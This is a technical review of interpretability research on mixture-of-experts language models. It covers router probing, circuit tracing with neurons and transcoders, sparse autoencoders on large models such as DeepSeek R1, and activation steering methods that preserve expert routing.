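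Ye and colleagues relied on the same linearity to separate the information a router uses from the information it does not use. A router for 128 experts can use at most 128 directions in a space of several thousand dimensions, and any component orthogonal to all of them cannot affect its choice. Yet a probe on this unused component predicted the layer's top expert about two thirds of the time. This is a clear example of a probe finding information that plays no causal role in the router's choice.

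The unreadable part was also the best predictor of the next layer's top expert, at 65–75%, compared with about 35% for the readable part. Ye and colleagues conclude that each layer's experts turn information the current router can't read into the signal the next router uses. Explaining one route therefore requires tracing how earlier layers produced that signal, which is itself a circuit problem.

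### From attention heads to experts

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested part of such a circuit by intervening on it in Qwen 1.5-MoE, a 24-layer model that combines four routed experts per token with shared expert capacity that is always on. The study used prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of". The researchers suspected that particular attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) detect what kind of fact the prompt asks for and so determine which experts run.

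They first suppressed one head in layer 19, and the average probability that the router gave to the top four experts fell by 54%. The model's mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, fell by 29%. An answer in second place, for example, counts for 0.5. In another run, they forced one layer-20 expert to stay on regardless of its router score, and the model recovered 85% of its original mean reciprocal rank. Finally, they used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path between two inputs, and traced 28% of the attribution for expert activations back to specific heads.

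The suppression result is good evidence that the head affects routing, but we can't tell from a lower probability how many tokens switched experts. Li and colleagues also don't describe suppressing any other head for comparison, so the routers may simply have reacted to an abnormal residual stream. If the head was still suppressed when the expert was forced, as their description suggests, then forcing the expert raised the score from 71% to 85% of its original value, undoing only about half of the damage.

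The integrated-gradients result is the weakest of the three. The method depends on gradients, so it has the same problem with switches. The example that Li and colleagues give also can't be right as printed, because it runs from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones.

They also tested the experts' importance by running Qwen 1.5-MoE with some of them switched off. With only the shared capacity, the right answer was among the model's top ten guesses 3% of the time. With only the top routed expert in each layer, it was never in the top ten. With both, it was there 82% of the time, compared with 85% for the full model, so the other routed experts added only three percentage points on these prompts. OLMoE has no shared expert and needed three routed experts to reach a similar level.

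Li and colleagues also conclude that the deeper Qwen model withstands the loss of experts better than OLMoE. When they blocked the ten most important experts, Qwen's score fell less than OLMoE's on four of the five kinds of fact in their main results. The exception was capital cities, where Qwen's score fell by 43% and OLMoE's fell by 24%, from 1.0 to 0.76. Their abstract instead gives OLMoE's loss on capital cities as 76%.

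### Neurons or transcoders

Circuit tracing also requires a choice of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use transcoder features, on the assumption that neurons are too polysemantic to be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons had often measured the output of the feed-forward layer, after its second matrix, where individual entries have no special status. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons themselves, before that matrix, and needed circuits about a hundred times smaller.

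They also changed how they scored each neuron. Their method, RelP, multiplies a neuron's activation (or its difference from the activation on a contrasting prompt) by a gradient. The gradient calculation treats the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants. Computing the scores takes one backward pass. The researchers then test the resulting circuit on the unmodified model.

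The main test was subject–verb agreement in the dense model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and m is the difference between the two logits. Arora and colleagues set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_nothing) / (m_model − m_nothing)

where m_nothing is the difference with every neuron at its average. If the full model's difference is 4, the circuit's is 3.8 and m_nothing is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing those 200 destroyed nearly all of the preference. SAE features did no better at the same circuit size.

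Neurons have practical advantages for MoE models in particular. They don't require training a dictionary, and each neuron belongs to a known expert. A transcoder that replaces a whole MoE layer also has to learn the router's switching, and its features no longer show which expert performed the computation.

Even a perfect transcoder could also use its whole dictionary to copy the neurons a layer already has. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) points out that one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, each with 512 neurons, for a total of 131,584. A typical transcoder for a model of that size has 262,144 features, or about two for each neuron. It could need both, since a neuron in these models can be positive or negative and the two signs can mean different things.

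The transcoders they trained on that layer did not even copy most of its neurons. Only about a quarter of the neurons had a closely matching feature, and the share rose to 44% when training started from the neurons' own directions. They advise against using transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer they replace, which for MoE models "practically means not using transcoders at all".

Their results on dense models explain why copying matters. In the later layers of these models, features that closely match a single neuron often account for about half or more of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 4B, they also supply almost all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer's gradients. They also make up most of the features that reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random seed. The remaining features can still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features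 that respond to specific two-word phrases, and found them for 76% of the phrases among transcoder features, almost none among a dense model's neurons, and 20% among the neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an MoE model. Like the k-sparse probing results, this suggests that MoE neurons are more specific than dense ones, although an MoE model also has far more neurons to choose from.

The case for neurons is not settled. Arora and colleagues tested only dense models and mention MoE routing only as a trend that favours their approach. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, at practical graph sizes, the best transcoders for dense Gemma models gave more complete graphs than neurons. They also found that neurons look as clean as transcoder features only when the neurons are strongly active, and are more polysemantic at ordinary levels of activity.

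A router makes the faithfulness test harder, because setting most of the network to average values changes the inputs to later routers and may send tokens to experts outside the circuit. The researcher can force the original route, but then the test no longer checks whether the circuit explains the routing.

Few ready-made alternatives exist. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists transcoders for dense models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and for one MoE model, gpt-oss-20b. Hardly any circuit-tracing methods have yet been designed around a router and treat the route as something to explain.

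### Attribution graphs of a mixture-of-experts model

Shabalin and Piotrowski built neuron graphs for MoE models in what they call a preliminary investigation. They manually inspected a handful of graphs for two Qwen models, one running 10 of 512 experts per token and the other 8 of 256. They then quantified their observations on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which runs 8 of 128 experts plus a shared one in each of its 30 layers. Their 23 short prompts covered code, non-English languages, factual recall, arithmetic and sequence continuation.

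In the Qwen graphs, many layers had one dominant expert, and that expert's neurons in the graph responded to similar themes. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that an expert may still be polysemantic as a whole, with a few of its neurons combining to represent each feature. If so, a graph of single neurons would split one feature across several nodes, and researchers would have to regroup those nodes.

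On Gemma, they added up the influence of each expert's neurons on the output and used the Gini index to measure how unequal the totals were. The index is 0 if all experts have equal influence and approaches 1 if one of very many experts has all of it. The average within a layer was 0.92. Some inequality is unavoidable because only eight experts run on each token. To account for this, they also calculated the index with each neuron's influence spread evenly over the eight experts active on its token, which gave 0.62.

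The gap between 0.92 and 0.62 probably overstates the concentration. Each neuron belongs to one expert, so a graph with few neurons will look concentrated even if they are scattered at random. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the calculation for layers with at least 20 routed neurons in every graph and got 0.88 against 0.55. But 20 equally influential neurons in 20 different experts out of 128 would already score 0.84. A better baseline would assign each neuron to a random active expert. The top two experts together carried more than half of a layer's routed influence, which is more direct evidence of concentration. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that Qwen 1.5-MoE needs little more than its top routed expert.

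The shared expert complicates this interpretation. In most layers, the routed experts' combined share of the influence barely reached half, if at all, and in the last five layers pruning removed all of their neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that routed experts may not matter much in some layers, or that the way attribution graphs are built may undercount them. A fixed route would be one reason for undercounting, because the graph then leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing later routes. However, this omission also applies to the shared expert's neurons.

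*Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also found that shared experts dominate. It studied 13 MoE models and counted how often each expert contained neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. In the models with shared experts, the ten experts counted most often on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were all shared. Shared experts run on every token, though, so they have far more chances to be counted. Routed experts can still be essential, since Qwen 1.5-MoE failed almost completely without them.

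A shared expert never switches off, so it behaves like a small dense layer, and existing circuit-tracing methods apply to it directly. But its neurons were largely polysemantic in the Qwen graphs, so if the shared expert is dominant, much of the computation would run through the part of the layer that is hardest to interpret.

### Do MoE models form their circuits differently?

All of this concerns finished models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, followed OLMoE-1B-7B and the dense OLMo-7B through training, to see when the neurons that store facts settle into place. Their measure, Gated-LPI (for "log-probability increase"), scores a neuron by how much more likely the right answer becomes when the neuron's output is added to the residual stream x:

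I = log p(answer | x + g·m·v) − log p(answer | x)

Here v is the direction the neuron writes, m is its activation and g is the router's weight for its expert. If adding the neuron raises the probability of "Ottawa" from 2% to 4%, the score is log 2, or 0.69. The formula treats g as fixed, so this is also a fixed-route method. It also computes the answer's probability directly from the stream at that layer, so it omits anything that later layers and routers do with the neuron's output.

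Wang and colleagues applied it to 906 facts and associations. In OLMoE, the 1% of feed-forward neurons whose importance grew most between two checkpoints accounted for 49% of the total gain, compared with 26% in OLMo. OLMoE's set of most important neurons was also more stable. From 100,000 to 600,000 training steps, roughly 40% of its top neurons carried over from one checkpoint to the next, compared with about 11% in OLMo. If this holds for other models, a circuit found midway through training would be more likely to persist in an MoE model than in a dense one.

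Some of the concentration may come from routing alone. On a narrow set of prompts, many experts rarely run, so their neurons can't gain importance. This raises the share of the top 1% regardless of what the model learns.

The masking experiments are harder to explain away. Wang and colleagues switched off the most important components and measured the drop in how often the right answer was among the top ten guesses:

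| Components switched off | OLMoE (MoE) | OLMo (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important attention head | 0.06% | 16% |
| Ten most important heads | 9% | 50% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35% | 96% |

Ten heads are also a larger share of OLMoE's 256 than of OLMo's 1,024. Wang and colleagues conclude that sparsity leads a model to spread its knowledge over more components. That would make MoE circuits sturdier but harder to find, because switching off one component at a time has little effect when others can do the same job.

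It is less clear whether sparsity is the cause. OLMoE trained on twice as much text as OLMo, with more code and mathematics in it, and has half as many layers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in training data may be a confound. The attention results make these alternative explanations hard to dismiss, because attention is dense in both models and routing can affect it only indirectly. Comparing a sparse and a dense model with the same training data and depth would be a much better test.

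### Training a router to be readable

Circuit analysis would be easier if each expert handled one task and the router recognised the task from something simple. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model can exist. It defines a task as a set of sentence templates plus a table of facts. For example, the template "★ is spoken widely in ★" goes with pairs such as English and Canada, or Hindi and India.

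The model in the proof has one layer, with two attention heads and a router that picks a single expert. One head records the template and the position reached in it, and the other records the subject, such as "Hindi". The router reads only the first head's output. Because every template and position has its own linearly independent vector, a single matrix can send each one to the expert for its task. That expert then supplies the next word of the template or looks up the fact. It needs at most

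L × (number of templates) + N

neurons, where L is the maximum template length and N bounds the size of the fact table. Five templates of up to ten words and a table of about 200 facts would take about 250 neurons, however many other tasks the model knows. Anyone tracing a circuit in this model could explain every route, since one known head determines it.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In experiments, Nandakumar and colleagues trained one-layer models on synthetic sentences built from a public database of facts. Ordinary training spread each task over many experts, with or without the usual penalty for uneven use. Tasks lined up with experts only when the researchers added a loss term that trained the router to send each task to its assigned expert. In this small setting, the change made routing readable and left accuracy about the same. Large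 language models train on text that nobody has divided into tasks, so the labels for such a loss would be hard to get.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) takes another approach that needs no task labels. Its router compares the direction of a token's vector with a reference direction for each expert, from which researchers can read the expert's function. Interventions on the experts changed the model's behaviour as those readings predicted. Experts behind ordinary linear routers showed similar effects, so the new router mainly makes the functions easier to read. Nobody has yet shown that this works in models with billions of parameters.

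## Sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1 and Qwen

Unlike circuit tracing, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can often be used on a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model without changes. Each expert runs on only some tokens, but the residual stream exists at every token, and an SAE that reads it receives only the sum of the active experts' outputs. If one expert writes 0.6 of the feature for Python code and another writes 0.4, the SAE gives the feature a strength of 1.0, just as it would if a dense layer had written all of it. Researchers can therefore train SAEs on very large MoE models, but the features don't show which experts produced them.

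### Steering DeepSeek R1

In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter MoE model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model, or for any model of that size. Both are for layer 37, according to the file names in the release. Goodfire trained one on R1's activations on Goodfire's own reasoning dataset and the other on R1's activations on OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. Many of the features correspond to behaviors of reasoning models, such as backtracking from a failed line of reasoning.

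Goodfire then steered R1 by strengthening single features. Strengthening a feature for division could make the model treat "What is 1024 times 2?" as a division problem, and strengthening a feature for answering quickly could cut short its thinking on "What is the meaning of life?" Goodfire usually steers from the first token of the response, but steering R1 worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

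Goodfire suspects that R1 treats this opening as part of the prompt, because more than 95% of its English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". The activations fit this explanation. Language models often have attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention and have unusually large activations. Goodfire normally finds them at the start of a response, but in R1 they appeared towards the end of the opening phrase.

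In most models, steering a feature too strongly makes the output obsessive and then incoherent. With some features, R1 first returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that reasoning training teaches the model to detect and correct a confused internal state.

Goodfire had not seen either effect in non-reasoning models, but this doesn't show whether reasoning training or architecture is responsible, because the models for which it had earlier released SAEs, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, are dense as well as non-reasoning. Training is still the better explanation for the effect of the opening phrase. The phrase comes from the training data, attention sinks also occur in dense models, and there is no obvious reason why routing would make steering start to work after "Okay, so".

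Routing is a more plausible explanation for the reversal. Adding αv to the residual stream shifts the score of every later expert by roughly α times the dot product of v and that expert's router vector. If expert A leads expert B by 2 points and each unit of α cuts the lead by 0.3, B replaces A once α passes 6.7. The new expert may not respond to the steered feature. Goodfire doesn't discuss this possibility. It would be easy to test by recording which experts are active at each steering strength, then repeating the steering with the original experts forced to stay on. Another good control would be a dense reasoning model, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs. Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features, hosts SAEs for it. If that model shows the same reversal, routing isn't needed to explain it.

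### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

Much of the work at this scale goes into collecting training data for the SAE. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* estimates that an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, an MoE model with a trillion parameters, needs billions. At 100 tokens per second, a first pass over 3 billion tokens would take about a year.

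Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program that runs large models efficiently across many GPUs. Some of the techniques SGLang uses for speed make activations hard to save. It combines tokens from unrelated documents into one batch, splits long documents into chunks, and divides the model among eight GPUs. Goodfire simplified the problem by running the model only on finished text, so that it could process many tokens at once. It also copied the residual stream just after the feed-forward output was added, when the GPUs had already combined their partial results.

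Each copy first goes to a reserved area of GPU memory, so the model can keep running. A background thread moves the copy to ordinary memory. Another thread sorts the batch back into documents, labels each vector with its token and position, and writes the compressed result to disk.

One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten machines finished collecting the activations in six hours. A more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The run used 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,400 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, excluding engineering and SAE training. The activations came from a single layer and took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. Goodfire trained an SAE on them and steered the model's chain of thought as the model wrote it, but the post includes no measurements of reconstruction or steering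 success.

The experts' outputs have already merged at this convenient place to copy activations. In a model that runs eight experts per token, saving each output separately would take roughly eight times the space. Saving only the experts' index numbers and routing weights would add very little data.

### Dense and MoE dictionaries in Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the best public material for comparing dense and MoE models. It provides SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of five dense and two MoE models. For each token, an SAE keeps a fixed number of its strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

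| Model | Type | Width of the stream | Features in the dictionary | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Dense | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 5,120 | 80K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 2,048 | 32K | 50 |
| | | | 128K | 100 |
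| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 2,048 | 32K | 50 |
| | | | 128K | 100 |

The standard dictionaries are all 16 times as wide as the stream. Only the MoE models also have dictionaries 64 times the width of the stream, which Deng and colleagues say are meant to capture more fine-grained features. They don't report testing whether MoE models need the extra width more than dense ones do. This is plausible because Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 18 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B but a stream of the same width, so more features may have to share the same 2,048 dimensions. But the wide dictionaries also have twice as many active features as the narrow ones, so comparing the two could not isolate the effect of width.

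Deng and colleagues give no reconstruction scores for any of the models. Most of their applications use dense models. For example, a handful of features from Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B detected toxic English text with an F1 above 0.90, with no additional classifier training.

The only application reported for a named MoE model is meant to prevent endless repetition, a rare failure in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches its length limit. The researchers looked for features that grew stronger between the first and last occurrence of a repeated token. During reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, they used these features to steer one answer in each group towards repetition, to give the model a bad example to learn from. In Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, repetition fell faster and further than under ordinary reinforcement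 learning.

The MoE model kept most of its other abilities. Its score on a multilingual mathematics test rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, while its score on a common-sense sentence-completion test fell from 70.2% to 69.2%. This is evidence that an SAE feature can change an MoE model's behaviour, but it is an easy test of the SAE because the steered answers were supposed to be bad. Deng and colleagues had first tried to steer the model towards better answers and found that this could damage fluency and wasn't enough for precise multi-step reasoning.

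### Which expert wrote a feature

Researchers can recover the experts' contributions if they keep the experts' outputs. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs on the output of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of on the residual stream. The encoder multiplies this output by a direction w for each feature and adds a constant b. Since the output is a weighted sum over experts, the strength of an active feature splits exactly:

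a = b + Σ gⱼ (w · Eⱼ(x))

If one expert contributes 1.5, a second 0.5 and the rest 0.2 together, and b is −0.2, the feature has a strength of 2.0. The first expert supplied 68% of the 2.2 total before b is added. The same algebra works for an SAE on the residual stream, but the sum then includes the token's starting vector and the contributions of every earlier attention layer and expert.

On average, the largest contributor to a feature in layer 30 supplied 51% of the total, while the largest routing weight was 23%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that contributions are far more concentrated than routing. Part of that gap would arise by chance. If the eight contributions were random draws from an exponential distribution, the largest would average 34% of the total, and unequal routing weights would raise that average further.

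They then averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens and counted an expert as dominating a feature if it supplied at least 20%. In each of the three layers, more than half of the features had exactly one dominant expert, and at least 85% had one or two. GPT-5.5 described up to 2,000 features for each expert in layer 30. For one expert, 87% of the descriptions were about Java development, compared with 2% for features sampled from the other experts. Another expert specialised in front-end web code, and a third in geometry.

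This looks hard to reconcile with Lasy and colleagues' finding that each expert handles many unrelated topics, but the two studies examined different features. Lasy and colleagues studied the features that predict when an expert runs, and Zhuo and colleagues studied the features it writes. An expert might run on many kinds of token and contribute much on only a few. Some of the new results also agree with Lasy and colleagues, since one expert's features were about both algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness. Zhuo and colleagues did not switch any experts off, so they have not tested whether removing an expert mainly affects the features it dominates.

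### Which features the router reads

A list of active features also doesn't show which of them affected the next router's choice. For example, Olson and colleagues found that routing in R1 depends slightly on word meaning, but the R1 SAEs alone can't show which features are responsible. Lasy and colleagues identified such features in two smaller models by ranking features by their effect on routing.

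How well SAE features predicted routing depended on the quality of the SAE, which is usually measured by the share of variance its reconstruction leaves unexplained. In gpt-oss-20b, layer 16 had the worst reconstruction of the five layers tested, with about a fifth of the variance unexplained. Features predicted routing least well at that layer, and it was the only one where the same number of neurons predicted routing better.

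An SAE may also lose the information a router needs. Training minimises the total error, so errors in low-variance directions add little to the loss, even if the router depends on those directions. Suppose one expert's router score is 0.1 higher than the next expert's, and the reconstruction error reduces that difference by 0.15. The model then selects a different expert when run on the reconstruction, even though the reconstruction looks accurate overall. In a dense model, the same small error would cause only a small change in the next layer.

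### How a few large activations distort the scores

Unexplained variance can be a badly misleading measure in any case. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the enormous values that a few tokens have in a few dimensions of the residual stream. In the middle layers of their models, these values caused 70% to 99.9% of all variance to lie along a single direction. If w₁ is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction U is

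U(total) = w₁ · U(main direction) + (1 − w₁) · U(everything else)

An SAE reconstructs the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. With w₁ at 0.99, an SAE that misses 30% of the remaining variance has a total error of only 0.3%. In the dense model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

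The large activations also distort the search for important features. Many SAEs rebuild the main direction by adding together several features. Each points partly along that direction, and their other components cancel. If one feature is removed, those components no longer cancel, so the feature looks important, but another training run divides the same direction among different features. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features typically had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

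Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the main direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred across runs rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. For existing SAEs, leaving out the features that point partly along the main direction gave a similar improvement.

All ten of Delisle and Tan's language models are dense. They also checked *Qwen-Scope*, but only the SAEs for the dense Qwen3-8B. In the early and middle layers, with the largest activations included, the error outside the main direction was 92 to 220 times the total error. Deng and colleagues had removed such activations when training the SAEs, and once Delisle and Tan also removed them from the test, the two errors were nearly equal. The SAEs then left 21% to 34% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

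MoE models may well have the same problem, and the attention sinks in R1 are one sign of it. The SAEs that Lasy and colleagues trained for OLMoE left between 0.7% and 22% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and massive activations could be the reason for very low values. But Deng and colleagues found extreme activations most often in two dense models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. If dense models are more affected, their SAEs will seem better than they are when compared with those of MoE models. For example, two SAEs that both miss 30% of the variance outside the main direction would explain 99.7% of the total if that direction's share of the variance, w₁, is 0.99, but only 85% if it is 0.5.

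### A like-for-like comparison

Testing whether SAEs work equally well on dense and MoE models would require an MoE model and two dense models, one matching its active parameters and the other its overall ability. All three would need to be trained on the same text and have the same depth, attention layers and residual stream width. The SAEs would need the same positions, training tokens and range of dictionary sizes, with several training runs for each setting. No such comparison appears to have been published.

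The scores should include the error outside the main direction and how much the model's predictions worsen when it runs on the reconstruction. These measures can give different results. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that doubling the number of active features in SAEs trained on dense Qwen3 models barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. For the MoE model, researchers should measure the effect on predictions twice, once with the routers selecting experts as usual and once with the original experts held fixed.

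The *Qwen-Scope* files already allow a rough version of this comparison. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both have SAEs with 32K features, 50 of them active per token, on a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. The models also differ in depth and ability, so a worse score for the MoE model wouldn't prove that routing caused it. An equal score would be more informative, because it would show that an SAE of the same width can work as well on a much larger model.

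## Activation steering in mixture-of-experts models

In an MoE model, a steering vector changes the experts' inputs, as intended. It can also change which experts run, which may be one reason DeepSeek R1 returned to its original behaviour under strong steering. Steering was developed on dense models, which have no experts to switch between, so its developers never had to consider this second effect.

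### How a steering vector changes the route

Take a layer that runs only the higher-scoring of two experts, and a residual stream of three numbers, h = (1.0, 0.9, 0.3). The router uses the first number as the score for expert A and the second as the score for expert B, and ignores the third. A wins by 1.0 to 0.9. A researcher now adds the steering vector v = (0, 0.3, 0.5):

h + v = (1.0, 1.2, 0.8)

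B wins by 1.2 to 1.0. If the researcher worked out v from tokens that A processed, B may respond to it quite differently. Setting the two numbers that the router reads to zero leaves (0, 0, 0.5), which gives

h + (0, 0, 0.5) = (1.0, 0.9, 0.8)

A still runs, and it receives a vector with 86% of the original length.

In a real model, the router reads only a small part of the stream. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it reads at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions, so only about 6% of a random vector's squared length would fall within them. Steering vectors aren't random, however, and Ye and colleagues found that routers give most weight to the entries of the stream that already have the largest activations. In their six models, a probe using only the largest 2% of entries predicted the top expert 38–78% of the time, compared with 1–4% for a random 2%. A steering vector that is large in those entries would disturb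 routing more than its length suggests.

### Keeping the original route

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, turn this trimming into a general method. Let R be the router's matrix, with one row per expert, and let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span those rows. The matrix

Π = I − QQᵀ

removes everything the router can read from a vector. For a steering vector u, the layer then receives

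h′ = h + Πu

Since RΠu = 0, every expert's score at this layer stays the same. This is called a null-space projection because Π projects u onto the null space of R, the set of vectors that R sends to zero. In the example, Π sets the first two numbers to zero.

The projection protects only the layer where the researcher adds the vector. The experts there now produce different outputs, which later routers may read. This is a real risk, because the part of the stream that one router can't read is also the best predictor of the next layer's top expert, as Ye and colleagues found. RARE therefore runs the model once without steering and stores the router inputs, h⁰. In the steered run, it replaces the input h′ at selected later layers with

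h̃ = h⁰ + Π(h′ − h⁰)

Suppose a later layer has the same router as before. Its input is (0.8, 0.7, 0.2) in the unsteered run and (0.6, 0.9, 0.7) in the steered run, and the steered input would select B. The difference is (−0.2, 0.2, 0.5). RARE keeps only the 0.5 and adds it to the unsteered input, so the layer receives (0.8, 0.7, 0.7) and A runs.

The correction works as intended on Mixtral. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the router scores of the steered and unsteered runs, which is zero when the scores are proportional. In the last 16 layers, ordinary steering produced distances of 0.04 to 0.12. With RARE, most were below 0.00001 and the largest was 0.004. These distances don't show how many tokens changed experts, but another experiment suggests that such changes matter. When the researchers forced Mixtral to keep its original experts, the average success rate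 of four existing steering methods rose from 9.5% to 51.8%.

### What RARE gains and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues tested RARE on six MoE models with between 8 and 128 experts per layer. For truthfulness, they built the steering vectors from 200 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on 200 others. A model scores a point when it gives the truthful answer a higher probability than any of the false ones.

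The factual editing test used 200 records from CounterFact, each of which pairs a true answer with a false replacement. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more likely than the true one. A second score measures whether the true answer is still more likely for a neighbouring fact. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should leave the Louvre in Paris.

They compared several ways of computing the vector u. The simplest is the difference between two averages. LowRank keeps only the part of that difference that lies along the main directions in which the activations vary. LDA gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same kind already vary a lot, and AffineGaussian reshapes the difference to match how each set of examples varies. The baseline was RepE, a steering method from dense models that does nothing to protect routing. The scores are averages over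 the six models:

| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Successful CounterFact edits | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| RepE | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| RARE with LowRank | 43.8% | 72.9% | 10.8% |
| RARE with difference of averages | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| RARE with LDA | 55.8% | 94.8% | 39.5% |
| RARE with AffineGaussian | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

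AffineGaussian succeeded on 96.3% of edits, but the model then kept the right answer for only 22.9% of neighbouring facts (last column), which makes the editing results much less impressive. If an edit meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome also makes the model place the Louvre there, it has mostly made "Rome" a more likely answer.

RARE has other drawbacks. It needs the additional unsteered run, and in a third set of experiments, on refusal, it lowered average accuracy on 228 MMLU exam questions from 77.8% to 67.8%. RepE lowered it slightly more, to 65.7%.

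It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from protecting the route. RARE and RepE use different vectors, and Zhang and colleagues don't report truthfulness or factual editing results for RARE's vectors without the protection. The choice of vector clearly matters for truthfulness. LowRank, which relies on the main directions of variation as RepE does, scored only 1.6 points higher than RepE even with the route protected. On factual editing, the gap in the same comparison is 44 points, which is harder to attribute to the vector alone, although the steering strengths may also have differed.

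### Does the route follow the subject?

RARE assumes that a model can change its behaviour without changing which experts it uses. Zhang and colleagues support this with evidence that routing depends more on the subject of a request than on the manner of the response. They measured differences in routing with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical routing probabilities and 1 for probabilities that don't overlap.

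Adding a prefix that prompts the model to refuse changed the routing of coding and translation requests by only 0.01 to 0.03, while switching from coding to translation changed it by 0.41. This comparison is not fair, because routing was measured on the request's own tokens, which are the same with and without the prefix but differ between coding and translation. The translation examples also came from a Cherokee–English collection, so some of the difference may reflect language rather than task.

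A comparison of harmful requests with harmless rewrites has a similar problem. A request for plans to ruin a city shares most of its words with a request for plans to build one, so it isn't surprising that such pairs differed less than random pairs did (0.10 versus about 0.23).

The best evidence comes from comparing different replies to the same request. In three models, a refusal and a compliant reply to the same request shared 7.2 to 7.9 of their eight most-used experts, while refusals of different requests shared 5.3 to 6.7. The subject of the request mattered more than the wording of the reply, even though refusals tend to sound alike. In Qwen3, however, the difference was less than half an expert.

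### Does routing interfere with ordinary steering?

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, reach a different conclusion about how much routing matters. They found that ordinary steering of refusal worked well in three MoE models with no protection for routing, whereas Zhang and colleagues found it weak in six models until they protected the route.

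Both papers include Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The number of steered layers is a more likely cause. Marbut and colleagues searched over layers and token positions for a single effective direction and applied it at one layer. Zhang and colleagues steered 20 of Mixtral's 32 layers and 20 of gpt-oss-20b's 24, so their vectors could change routing at many more points. Marbut and colleagues' search also favoured directions that left the model's other predictions intact, which may have excluded the directions that disrupted routing most.

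The baselines differ as well. When Zhang and colleagues removed the protection from their own vectors, they kept the steering strength fixed, although the best strength may be different without it. They also didn't test a single direction found by search. Routing may therefore interfere mainly with steering at many layers at once. Forcing the original experts to stay on, the same check needed for R1, would show whether changes in routing weaken steering with a single-layer direction.

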